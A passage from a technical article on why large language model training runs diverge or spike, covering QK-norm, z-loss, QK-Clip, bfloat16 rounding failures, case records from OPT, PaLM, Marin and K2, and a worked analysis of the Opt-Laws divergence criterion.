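Qk-layernorm is one version of a fix that engineers now usually call QK-norm. If normalization gives every query and key a root-mean-square entry of 1, then a query and a key with d entries each have length √d, and their dot product is at most d. Attention divides this product by √d, so the logit is at most √d. With d = 64, no logit can exceed 8, however large the weights become.

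Many models also learn a gain that multiplies the normalized vectors, so the attention logits can grow large again. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), on a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, reports that these gains kept growing despite QK-norm. The loss barely changed and the gradient norm rose only later, so there was little early warning. The team removed the learned gains and kept only a bounded learned coefficient for each attention head, which adjusts the scaling to the length of the input.

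*OLMoE* (2024) found that QK-norm prevented a large spike in the gradient norm but reduced training throughput by almost 10%. QK-norm may also bring little benefit at low learning rates. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) continued training a language model with 360 million weights at three learning rates, with and without QK-norm. At the lowest rate, 0.00003, the version without QK-norm did slightly better. At 0.001, QK-norm removed the instability and gave the lowest loss of all six runs, 2.496.

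### What z-loss does

Z-loss acts on the softmax denominator, Z, which is the sum of e to the power of each output logit. It adds this term to the training loss:

λ · (ln Z)², usually with λ = 0.0001

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, ln Z is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006 nats. Adding 100 to every logit raises ln Z to 102.4 and the penalty to 1.05 nats, which strongly pushes the optimizer to undo the shift. A shift of −100 gives a penalty of about the same size. But if only the third logit falls to −1,000, ln Z hardly changes, so z-loss does almost nothing to correct a single very negative logit.

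Stollenwerk and colleagues repeated the small-model test for the output layer with five sizes from 16 million to 221 million weights, using the same seven peak rates. They compared z-loss with weight decay and three alternatives. Soft-capping squeezes every logit into a range of −30 to 30. Centering subtracts the average output embedding from all of them after each step, which would turn logits of 1,002, 1,001 and 1,000 into 1, 0 and −1. The third alternative, μ-loss, penalizes the size of that average. These are the sensitivities for models with separate input and output embeddings:

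| Fix | 16 million weights | 57 million | 221 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.306 | 0.508 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.102 | 0.253 |
| z-loss | 0.054 | 0.235 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Centering | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| μ-loss | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

Z-loss helped a great deal, but it made all seven learning rates usable at only one of the five model sizes, whereas soft-capping did so at four. This kind of divergence is partly random, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little.

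The final-loss threshold of 6 that Xie and colleagues use to label failed runs may miss some that diverge through their output logits. The unprotected 16-million-weight model had a sensitivity of 0.306 over seven learning rates, so the gaps between its final losses and its best loss add up to 2.1 nats. No single run could therefore have ended more than 2.1 nats above the best, and a final loss could exceed 6 only if the best was above 3.9.

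### Two failures foreseen

Wortsman and colleagues also used their small models to forecast trouble in a larger one. For the attention failure, the procedure was:

1. Train models of several sizes without qk-layernorm at each learning rate.
2. Record the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000.
3. For each learning rate, fit a quadratic curve of this value against model size.
4. Extend the curve to the next size and check whether it crosses 10,000, since every run above that value had diverged.

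At a peak learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size up. They then trained a model of that size, with 4.8 billion weights, and it diverged. Its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

This is a forecast because it needed only runs of smaller models, but it is only one successful case. Step 2,000 is also 40% of the way through the warmup, when the learning rate was still 0.004. Much earlier, the logits were not a useful signal, and much later, the unstable runs had already diverged.

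To check that 10,000 was not a coincidence of these runs, they forced the logits of a 10-million-weight model to chosen sizes. The loss got worse at around 1,000. By 10,000 it was higher than the loss of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can predict each token only from the one before it.

The other forecast concerned steps that become too small. The constant ε that AdamW adds to √v̂ is normally 10⁻⁸, far below typical gradients. As models and learning rates grew, the gradients shrank towards ε. The update is 50% of its intended size if √v̂ equals ε, and 9% if √v̂ is a tenth of ε.

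Wortsman and colleagues trace the shrinking gradients to growing weights. Larger weights make each layer's output larger, and these outputs add up across layers. The final normalization divides by the size of their sum, so doubling that size halves the gradient that flows back through it.

They tested this on a 4.8-billion-weight model at a peak learning rate of 0.3. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. The stability condition would not have predicted that divergence, since a larger ε lowers the preconditioned curvature. But the learning rate was hundreds of times higher than in most production runs.

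### OLMo, Marin and Kimi

Open training projects have since adopted both fixes. The Allen Institute for AI describes its OLMo 2 models in Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. They use QK-norm, a z-loss with λ = 0.00001, and normalization after each attention and feed-forward layer instead of before it. All three models had 2,000 warmup steps:

| Weights | Width | Tokens per step | Peak learning rate |
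|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4,096 | 4.2 million | 0.0003 |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 8.4 million | 0.0009 |
| 32 billion | 5,120 | 8.4 million | 0.0006 |

The 13-billion-parameter model trained at three times the learning rate of the smaller one. Its larger batch may explain part of the difference, but a rule that always lowers the learning rate as models grow, like the one from Kaplan and colleagues, would have given it a lower rate than the smaller model.

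Marin, a project that trains language models in public, provides a near-controlled comparison at large scale. Its 32-billion-parameter model had the same dimensions as OLMo 2's but left out QK-norm, because Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it. The peak learning rate was 0.0007, with 34 million tokens per step. For about 70,000 steps, the loss spiked more often than in the 8-billion-parameter model but recovered.

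The team first tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.2, then clipped AdamW's updates, then skipped steps with unusually large updates. These measures made the spikes less severe but did not eliminate them, and at 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. Restarting with rebuilt optimizer averages stabilized training for a few thousand steps before it became unstable again. Muon also eventually failed. The training recipe included z-loss, which did not prevent these problems.

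The team then added QK-norm to the model from step 80,000 and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), and stopped spiking. The spikes had returned after the earlier restart, so restarting alone probably does not explain the improvement. Marin does not report the attention logits, so the evidence that they caused the spikes is that adding QK-norm stopped them.

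Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Its developers trained it with Muon, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a test model with 53 billion weights, the largest logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. QK-norm did not suit Kimi K2's type of attention, which saves memory by storing compressed keys, so the model needed a different remedy.

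Their method, QK-Clip, checks each attention head's largest logit after every step and, if it exceeds 100, shrinks the weights that produce that head's queries and keys. In ordinary attention, if a head's largest logit were 400, QK-Clip would halve both sets of weights to bring it back to 100. In the full run, the largest logits hit the cap early and fell to a stable range only after about 30% of the steps. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model trained with Muon that uses QK-Clip for the same reason.

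QK-Clip may not prevent divergence at every learning rate. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) shows how to apply QK-norm to the type of attention Kimi uses by storing one extra number per key. In a test at a deliberately high learning rate of 0.02, the model with QK-Clip diverged at step 884, while the one with QK-norm kept learning.

### Models of the same size with different limits

The models below all have between 0.8 and 1.3 billion weights, so a formula that predicts the highest safe learning rate from the number of weights alone must give nearly the same answer for all of them. The first two rows come from *KiteNorm* (2026), which proposes normalizing after each layer with a penalty that regulates variance, and compares this with the common design of normalizing before each layer.

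| Study | Weights | Design | Result at high peak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KiteNorm* | 1.3 billion | Normalization before each layer | Spikes at 0.001 and 0.002, diverges at 0.005 |
| *KiteNorm* | 1.3 billion | Normalization after each layer, variance penalty | No spikes at the same rates |
| Hugging Face | 1 billion | Its baseline model | Trains at 0.005, diverges at 0.05 |
| Cai and colleagues | 0.8 billion | QK-norm and gated attention | Finishes training at 0.04 |
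| Wortsman and colleagues | 1.2 billion | QK-norm and z-loss | Trains at 0.3 |

Only the first two rows come from a controlled comparison, since the other studies differ in data, batch size and run length. Even so, the failure at 0.005 and the success at 0.3 differ by a factor of 60, far more than a moderate difference in size would explain. The fixes also do not always transfer between designs. Adding the variance penalty to the model that normalizes before each layer made it less stable.

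Very small architectural changes can also affect stability. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 162 million weights, using the same random seeds and settings, that differed only in whether their normalization layers had learnable gains. The gains add a negligible number of weights, but across five pairs they greatly reduced sudden loss spikes. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, likewise found that fluctuations in the gradient norm depended strongly on the architecture, and that a run that finishes is not necessarily stable.

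The critical rate in Xie and colleagues' divergence rule depends only on model size and run length, so it would be the same for Marin's model before and after the switch to QK-norm. An engineer who changes the attention or normalization layers would have to refit the rule.

Training small versions of the new design at high learning rates can show, with less compute, which failures it is prone to, but cannot guarantee that a large run at a normal rate is safe. Chen and colleagues caution that spikes provoked by unusually high rates may differ from those that arise naturally in larger models, and Marin's smaller model did not show the problems that appeared at 32 billion weights.

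## Loss spikes that appear late in long runs

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model developed persistent loss spikes around step 70,000, long after warmup had ended, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Teams training large models have had the same problem since at least 2022, and they usually deal with it during the run.

### PaLM and OPT-175B

The loss of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, spiked about 20 times during training, according to *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training. Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped some of the data. Bad data can't have been the whole cause, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the PaLM team saw no spike when it replayed the same batches from different checkpoints.

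Meta planned to train OPT-175B with 2,000 warmup steps, a peak learning rate of 0.00012 and a slow linear decay (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Each step covered about 2 million tokens. Whenever the loss diverged, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued at a lower learning rate, so the actual schedule has several unplanned dips.

When Meta's training diverged, the loss scalar tended to crash to zero and the final layer's activations tended to jump in size. The loss scalar is a large factor by which the training code multiplies the loss before it computes the gradients. It was needed because Meta stored the weights in float16, a format in which very small gradients round to zero. The code lowers the factor whenever a value overflows. To recover from a divergence, the team restarted from a checkpoint where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which the activations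 shrank.

Other remedies had mixed results. Tightening gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training helped. Resetting the loss scalar sometimes rescued the run. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent made the loss plateau quickly, so the team went back to AdamW.

### Counting spikes

These accounts don't say what size of jump counts as a spike, which makes runs hard to compare. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open model with 70 billion weights, gives a definition:

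z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

A step counts as a spike if its z-score is above 5. The z-score is the loss minus its median over the preceding 1% of the run, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD, which is the median distance between the loss and that moving median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. In one example from *K2-Horizon*, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, which gave a z-score of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012, and a loss above about 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

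K2-V2 trained for 1.25 million steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00015 and a cosine decay. The vast majority of its loss spikes came in the first 40% of the run, especially the first 20%. A severe one appeared near step 464,000, 37% of the way through, when the learning rate was still about 70% of its peak.

The K2-Horizon models mostly held the peak learning rate to the end of pretraining, and their spikes were spread much more evenly. The table gives rates calculated from the published counts. Consecutive high-loss steps count as one spike, and a rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

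| Weights (billions) | Peak learning rate | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Share of spikes in first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0008 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 3.8 | 0.0004 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 6.9 | 0.0003 | 36.6 | 3.9 | 43% |
| 32 | 0.00015 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 52% |
| 36 (4.7 active per token) | 0.0004 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 376 (24 active), first phase | 0.00014 | 39.5 | 13.8 | 49% |
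| 376 (24 active), second phase | 0.00014 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 62% |

The spike rates cover only the steps that led to the final model, while the last column also includes spikes on branches the team abandoned. If spikes came at a constant rate, 40% of them would fall in the first 40% of a run. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, 43% did, so it never reached a clearly safer stretch of training.

The smallest model was the only one with a cosine decay, and 91% of its spikes came early. The K2-Horizon team suspects that holding the learning rate constant lets spikes persist. That fits the K2-V2 record, but the models also differ in size, architecture and data. Training the same model with both schedules would isolate the schedule's effect.

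After pretraining, the largest model went through further stages on longer texts. In the last three, which used a tenth of the peak learning rate, it had ten spikes in 24,500 steps, at least as many per step as before. These spikes were smaller, with z between 5.0 and 5.8, compared with a median of about 17 in the first phase of pretraining. Seven of the ten came in a stage so short that the baseline covered only about 35 steps, so some may be artifacts of a noisy baseline.

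Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. The models with 6.9 and 32 billion weights trained on the same batches in the same order, with 3,000 warmup steps and 1.1 million total steps, but the smaller one spiked four times as often. Its peak learning rate was twice as high. However, the team scaled the peak rate roughly with the inverse square root of model size, and relative to that rule the larger model's rate was slightly higher. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since the same jump gets a higher z-score in a run with a less noisy loss.

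*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small-model run on 400 billion tokens that skipped 10 of its 80,957 optimizer steps, all in two incidents.

### The gradient norm as a warning

Engineers watch the gradient norm, the length of the whole gradient vector, hoping it will rise before the loss does. The K2-Horizon team tested this by modeling the chance that a spike begins at each step of the largest model's run, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. The gradient norm over the last ten steps helped predict a spike, but norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not. When the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second.

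Even a large rise only weakly predicts a spike. The first phase had 267 spikes over 210,000 steps, including those on abandoned branches, so the chance of a spike at any given step was about 0.13%. A rise of three standard deviations multiplies the odds by about 7, but the chance stays below 1%. The team notes that a rise so close to the spike may be the start of the spike itself.

Marin's engineers found the gradient norm more useful for predicting loss spikes. Their norm was typically about 0.2, and much larger values often preceded a spike. They also saw that a jump in the size of the weight updates always came before a spike. However, they made these observations by looking back from spikes, while K2-Horizon's model also counts large norms that no spike followed. Both results are consistent with large norms occurring shortly before most spikes and also at many other times.

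A few steps of warning are enough for code that clips or skips an update automatically. Marin's gradient norm was usually 0.2, so a clipping limit of 1.0 let through gradients up to five times larger than normal. The team therefore lowered the limit to 0.2 around step 56,400. In K2-Horizon's largest model, a limit of 1.0 clipped gradients on 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and the spikes continued.

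### When to leave a spike alone

Most spikes need no response. Half of the spikes in the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest model lasted four steps or fewer. The K2-V2 team left narrow spikes alone because each restart uses compute, and rolled back only for wide spikes, which sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

The height of a spike is a poor predictor of how much it harms training. Marin's team had tolerated many tall spikes because the loss soon returned to its earlier path and the model was learning well for its compute. The spike that made them change the architecture was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss didn't return to its earlier path.

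Both K2 teams automated the decision to restart with two thresholds, one for how long the loss stays high and one for how high it gets. On K2-Horizon's largest model, where the loss was usually about 0.9, a monitor checked recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 on at least one of them, the monitor restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. These thresholds suit only that run, and the team has to reset them if the normal loss changes.

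This procedure failed repeatedly in one run. Near step 199,555, the loss rose about twentyfold, to roughly 18, and training restarted from step 199,500. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. The run got past this point only after going back to step 196,000. More spikes followed, and near step 200,520 the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before an engineer took it back to step 200,000. The team deliberately sets no limit on these restarts, because repeated failures from one checkpoint are a sign that a person should choose an earlier one.

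Deep rollbacks waste a lot of compute. The deepest in the 6.9-billion-weight run discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens, which is more text than OPEN-1B was trained on in total.

### Triggers and the underlying instability

If restarts from one checkpoint keep failing but a restart from an older one succeeds, that suggests a fault in the weights or in AdamW's running averages. Chen and colleagues tested this on fast spikes, which they caused by training small models at very high learning rates. They used models without learnable normalization gains, which had far more of these spikes than models with gains.

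During a fast spike, a few tokens have losses of 100 nats or more. If 0.2% of the tokens in a batch have a loss of 100 nats, the average rises by 0.2 nats. Chen and colleagues found that leaving out as little as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well.

The worst prediction in one spike came after a passage ending in "The Command", where the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model gave a logit of 782 to the unrelated ending "ible", and the loss on this token was 610 nats. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7 nats, a reasonable value because "ery" makes no sense after a comma. Replacing tokens at other positions in the passage often lowered the loss too. Because the effect depends so heavily on context, it would be hard to find and remove text that triggers such losses in advance.

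They also skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average, and restored the optimizer's state from before that batch. The spikes soon returned, even when they rolled back two states. A batch can therefore set off a spike in an already unstable model, but removing the batch leaves the model unstable. PaLM's engineers got through their spikes by both rolling back and skipping data, and the rollback may have mattered more.

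*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, lists it as an open problem whether loss spikes in large models are crossings of the stability threshold, jumps from a sharp region of the loss to a flatter one, or escapes from one valley of the loss to another. According to Sakip and colleagues, a sudden increase in batch size and learning rate can also trigger a spike, because AdamW's average of squared gradients lags behind the change.

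### Time-bomb spikes and rounding

Learnable gains removed most fast spikes, but Chen and colleagues found a slower failure in models with these gains. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Two runs with different peak learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to climb steadily and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike.

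A short run can end before a loss spike appears. This happened in the shorter runs when models with 28 million weights were trained at a peak learning rate of 0.1 for 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens.

Drift in the output logits causes these spikes. The drift is harmless until rounding erases the differences between the logits. Rounding gets coarser as the average logit grows, because bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Its values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

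To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the output layer alone. One group of runs used 32-bit precision throughout the layer, a second used the usual mixed method of storing the weights in 32 bits and multiplying them in bfloat16, and a third used bfloat16 throughout. The table shows how many of five runs with different random seeds developed a time bomb at each peak rate. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

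| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bfloat16 only | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those failed, which is strong evidence that rounding turns this growth into a failure. The researchers also measured the rounding error by recomputing the logits in 32 bits from the same internal state and comparing them with the bfloat16 values. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

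Here, a time bomb is a run whose loss was at least 0.01 nats above its best at three consecutive evaluations after the halfway point. This is far stricter than the threshold Xie and colleagues use, a final loss of 6, so some of these runs would count as successes under their rule.

The peak rates are also far above those of production runs, although production runs last longer. If Adam keeps pushing the average logit in the same direction, the drift should depend on the sum of the learning rate over all steps. That sum is about 600 for the mixed runs at a peak of 0.01 (122,000 steps at roughly half the peak on average) and 440 for K2-Horizon's 3.8-billion-weight model. By this crude measure, a long production run isn't far below the highest setting at which all five runs stayed healthy. But the small models were trained without weight decay, and weight decay delays time bombs. They also used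 smaller batches, which make time bombs happen earlier.

Computing the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct fix, but it is slow and doubles the memory for the logits, often the largest set of intermediate values in training. Z-loss and centering kept the rounding error small and prevented late loss spikes across five seeds at a peak learning rate of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues propose another fix: replacing AdamW with stochastic gradient descent with momentum in the output layer only. This removes the source of the drift because it treats every token's row alike. It needs a momentum of 0.99, because without AdamW's rescaling the updates for rare tokens become very small. In tests of fast spikes at peak learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3, it was stable at every rate, while models with z-loss or centering failed at the highest ones. It did noticeably worse than the other fixes when the output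 layer used only bfloat16.

### Rounding in the attention gradients

Rounding can also cause late failures in attention layers. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a model with 450 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a widely used fast implementation of attention. Training went normally for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm rose to about a thousand times its earlier size. The final loss was 0.2 nats worse than with 32-bit attention. No value became NaN, so a check for invalid numbers would have missed the problem.

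The gradient for a query is a weighted sum of the keys. The weights add up to zero, so whatever the keys have in common should cancel, but rounding errors in the weights leave some of it behind. For example, two keys of 101 and 99 with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give a gradient of 1.01 − 0.99 = 0.02. If rounding makes the second weight 0.4% too small, which is about the largest error bfloat16 allows, the gradient becomes 0.024, which is 20% too high. With keys of 1,001 and 999, the same rounding error triples the gradient. The error appears late because the keys grow and attention gets sharper during training.

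When the researchers recomputed the backward pass of just two layers in 32 bits, almost all of the excess gradient disappeared. Their full correction also restores the cancellation, and it reduced the typical error in the query gradients from 219% to 0.34%. The correction makes each training step 4.7% longer, and the model reached the same loss as one with 32-bit attention.

### What the settings could reveal in advance

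Warmup length is the least useful of the three predictors for these failures. Five of the K2-Horizon models used the same 3,000-step warmup, but their spike rates differ by a factor of more than 13, and most of the spikes came hundreds of thousands of steps after warmup ended.

OPT-175B's peak learning rate was high for its size, and engineers could have noticed this warning sign before training. K2-Horizon's learning rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, so multiplying each rate by the square root of the active weights, in billions, gives a nearly constant figure between 0.0007 and 0.0009. The figure is about 0.00065 for Meta's 66-billion-weight model and 0.0016 for OPT-175B, roughly twice the top of K2-Horizon's range. OPT-175B's rate was also 50% higher than the 66-billion-weight model's, with the same batch size. However, this is only one run, and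 it used an older architecture and float16. The same calculation would not have predicted the 43 rollbacks that K2-Horizon's 6.9-billion-weight model needed.

A rule that includes run length could in principle predict late loss spikes, since they become more likely with a higher peak learning rate and a longer run. It would have to be fitted to runs long enough to fail, because short trials at the same rate show no sign of the problem. Even then, it could give only a probability at some settings. At a peak of 0.03, for example, two of five otherwise identical runs failed.

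A rule that uses only settings such as peak learning rate, warmup and model size leaves out the number format, the attention code and the normalization gains, each of which decided whether a model in these experiments failed. A rule fitted to final losses also misses failures that operators repaired during the run. All of K2-Horizon's pretraining runs finished, so even the one with 43 rollbacks would count as a success.

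## The Opt-Laws rule for predicting divergence

The R criterion, which Xie and colleagues published with their Opt-Laws, predicts divergence from the peak learning rate, warmup length, model size and run length. An engineer can calculate R by hand before training starts. The run will probably diverge if R is above 1 and probably won't if R is below 1.

### Time spent above a critical rate

Optimization theory usually requires the peak learning rate to stay below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature the loss has anywhere. The threshold of 2 divided by the sharpness varies with the weights, and 2/L is its lowest value. Xie and colleagues do not use 2/L directly because estimating L for a neural network is an unsolved problem, and because a peak above 2/L does not always cause divergence and can even speed up convergence.

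Their own grid of small training runs also supported this, since some peak learning rates that made a model diverge after a short warmup worked after a longer one. They therefore hypothesize that divergence depends on how long the learning rate stays above a critical value, η_L, compared with how much warmup the model gets below it. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it, but it fits the curvature explanation of warmup, in which training at a low rate gives the sharpness time to fall.

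### Comparing two areas

Suppose the learning rate rises linearly from zero for *a* steps, then falls linearly to zero at step *S*. Plotted against the step number, the schedule is a triangle with base *S* and height η_max. A horizontal line at height η_L marks off two smaller triangles.

The first is the part of the schedule above the line. It has the same shape as the whole triangle, but its height is only η_max − η_L, so its base is S·(η_max − η_L)/η_max. Its area is half the base times the height:

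area above η_L = S·(η_max − η_L)² / (2·η_max)

The second is the part of the warmup before the rate reaches η_L. That takes a·η_L/η_max steps, and the height is η_L:

warmup area below η_L = a·η_L² / (2·η_max)

Dividing the first area by the second removes the factor 2·η_max:

ratio = S·(η_max − η_L)² / (a·η_L²)

For example, in a run of 1,000 steps with 100 warmup steps, a peak learning rate of 0.003 and a critical rate of 0.002, the learning rate is above the critical rate from about step 67 to step 400. The area above the critical rate is 0.167 and the warmup area below it is 0.067, so the ratio is 2.5.

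The ratio ignores the end of the decay, when the learning rate is below η_L again. Xie and colleagues don't explain this choice, but a low rate at the end would be unlikely to save a run that had already failed.

As they first describe the idea, training should succeed if the warmup area is the larger of the two, which means a ratio below 1. The criterion they fit replaces this limit of 1 with a constant, ĉ₃, estimated from the data:

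R = S·(η_max − η_L)² / (ĉ₃·a·η_L²)

### The formula for the critical rate

The critical rate depends on the run length S and the number of weights N:

η_L = min( η_max, ĉ₁·S^α₁ / (ĉ₂·N^α₂) )

If a run's peak learning rate never reaches the fitted critical rate, the minimum makes η_L equal to η_max. R is then zero, and the criterion predicts success however short the warmup is.

Both exponents are positive, so η_L falls as models grow and rises as runs get longer. Xie and colleagues explain the first trend by arguing that L tends to increase with model size. They cite *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), but that paper studies how quickly a network's output can change with its input, which is different from the curvature of the loss. Curvature also doesn't always increase with model size. In one parametrization, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021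 that the highest sharpness reached during training fell as networks got wider. Better support for the trend is that larger language models do tend to diverge at lower learning rates.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the second trend arises because a longer run has more time to correct the damage from too high a peak. This concerns the highest rate that a run survives, not the rate that gives the lowest loss. According to *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, the best learning rate falls as runs get longer, so the two rates could move in opposite directions.

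### Fitted values and units

Xie and colleagues fitted the constants to their grid of small runs. As first published, the grid had four models, runs of 10 and 30 billion tokens, peaks from 0.001 to 0.015, and warmups from 128 to 6,000 steps. The revised paper prints the same five values as the first version:

| Constant | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ĉ₁ | 1.76 | scales η_L up |
| ĉ₂ | 33.21 | scales η_L down |
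| α₁ | 0.218 | effect of run length on η_L |
| α₂ | 0.5 | effect of model size on η_L |
| ĉ₃ | 292.03 | how much area above η_L the warmup can offset |

Only the ratio of ĉ₁ to ĉ₂ matters, so the rule really has four adjustable numbers.

The constants work only in particular units. Although the formula describes S and a as steps, an engineer has to convert both to billions of tokens and then square them. N is in billions of weights, and every learning rate is divided by 0.015, the highest peak in the grid. Here is the full calculation for a model with 0.58 billion weights, 10 billion tokens, 256 warmup steps and a peak of 0.009:

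1. Convert to billions of tokens. S is 10, and a is 256 × 2,048 × 2,048 / 10⁹ = 1.074.
2. Square both, which gives 100 and 1.153.
3. Divide the peak by 0.015, which gives 0.6.
4. Calculate the critical rate: 1.76 × 100^0.218 / (33.21 × 0.58^0.5) = 4.80 / 25.3 = 0.190. This is below 0.6, so η_L is 0.190, or 0.00285 in ordinary units.
5. Calculate R = 100 × (0.6 − 0.190)² / (292.03 × 1.153 × 0.190²) = 1.4.

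R is above 1, and this run did diverge. If the engineer forgot to square S and a, R would be 0.57 and the run would look safe. Using raw steps instead of billions of tokens would put η_L at 0.031, above every peak learning rate in the grid, so no run of this model would look dangerous.

Xie and colleagues report that squaring S and a made the fit more stable. Squaring also adds an extra factor of S/a, so R is no longer a ratio of two areas. R reaches 1 when the ratio of the area above η_L to the warmup area below it is 292 times the warmup fraction. This ratio is about 3 for a 1% warmup and 73 for a 25% warmup. The original idea that the two areas should balance holds only for a warmup of about 0.3%.

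This makes the rule hard to extend to other schedules. The published formula covers only a linear warmup followed by a linear decay. A run that holds its peak for most of training has far more area above η_L than this triangular schedule, and an engineer could calculate that area, but it is unclear how to apply the squares to a different shape.

### Which weights to count

The models in the grid are mixtures of experts. Their feed-forward layers come in eight versions, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. N counts all the weights, including experts that a given token does not use. The table shows the critical rate for the four models in the grid and for a larger one that Xie and colleagues used as a test:

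| Total weights (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Layers | Width | η_L at 10 billion tokens | η_L at 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 0.019 | 4 | 128 | 0.0143 | 0.0231 |
| 0.17 | 0.093 | 12 | 384 | 0.0053 | 0.0085 |
| 0.58 | 0.27 | 12 | 768 | 0.0028 | 0.0046 |
| 1.90 | 0.75 | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| 4.05 | 1.56 | 24 | 1,536 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 |

The two ways of counting give the same result for a model without experts, and it is not obvious which one the fitted constant should match. Using 0.27 instead of 0.58 for the third model would raise its critical rate from 0.0028 to 0.0042.

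The second and third models have the same depth, but the third is twice as wide and its critical rate is 46% lower. That is close to the 50% drop expected if the critical rate were proportional to 1/n, where n is the width. Haas and colleagues measured a smaller decline for AdamW with ordinary layer normalization, about 1/√n, or 29% when the width doubles. The exponent of 0.5 also reflects depth, because the grid's models get deeper as well as wider and the rule can't separate the two effects.

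### The highest safe peak

The criterion becomes much easier to use once it is solved for the peak. With S and a squared, R can be written as:

R = (S/a)² · (η_max/η_L − 1)² / 292.03

Setting R to 1 and taking the square root of both sides gives the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure. The square root of 292.03 is 17.1, and a/S is the warmup fraction, so a run is safe when

η_max < η_L · (1 + 17.1 × warmup fraction)

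In ordinary units, the critical rate is

η_L ≈ 0.000795 · D^0.436 / √N

where D is the run length in billions of tokens and N is the number of weights in billions. The constant is 0.015 × 1.76 / 33.21, and the exponent is twice 0.218 because of the squaring.

In this form, η_L is the highest safe peak for a run with no warmup at all. Each percentage point of warmup raises the limit by 17% of η_L. For the model with 0.58 billion weights and 10 billion tokens, which takes about 2,384 steps, the limits are:

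| Warmup fraction | Warmup steps | Highest safe peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 0.0033 |
| 5% | 119 | 0.0053 |
| 25% | 596 | 0.015 |

The first two rows are slightly outside the evidence, because the shortest warmup in the grid was 128 steps. Xie and colleagues describe the results of four runs with this model and run length, which fall on both sides of the predicted boundary:

| Warmup steps | Peak | Highest safe peak | R | Result |
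|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.006 | 0.0081 | 0.36 | final loss 2.64 |
| 256 | 0.009 | 0.0081 | 1.4 | diverged |
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.0133 | 0.09 | final loss 2.66 |
| 512 | 0.009 | 0.0133 | 0.35 | final loss 2.64 |

The constants come from this grid, so the agreement is not an independent test. The warmup term is needed to separate these runs, because a peak of 0.009 failed with 256 warmup steps and worked with 512. The formula also gives the shortest safe warmup for a chosen peak, as a share of the run, which is (η_max/η_L − 1)/17.1. For a peak of 0.009, that is 12.6%, or about 300 steps.

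This is much less warmup than Topollai and Choromanska's quadratic model demands, although the stability threshold in their model is not the same quantity as η_L, so the comparison is only rough:

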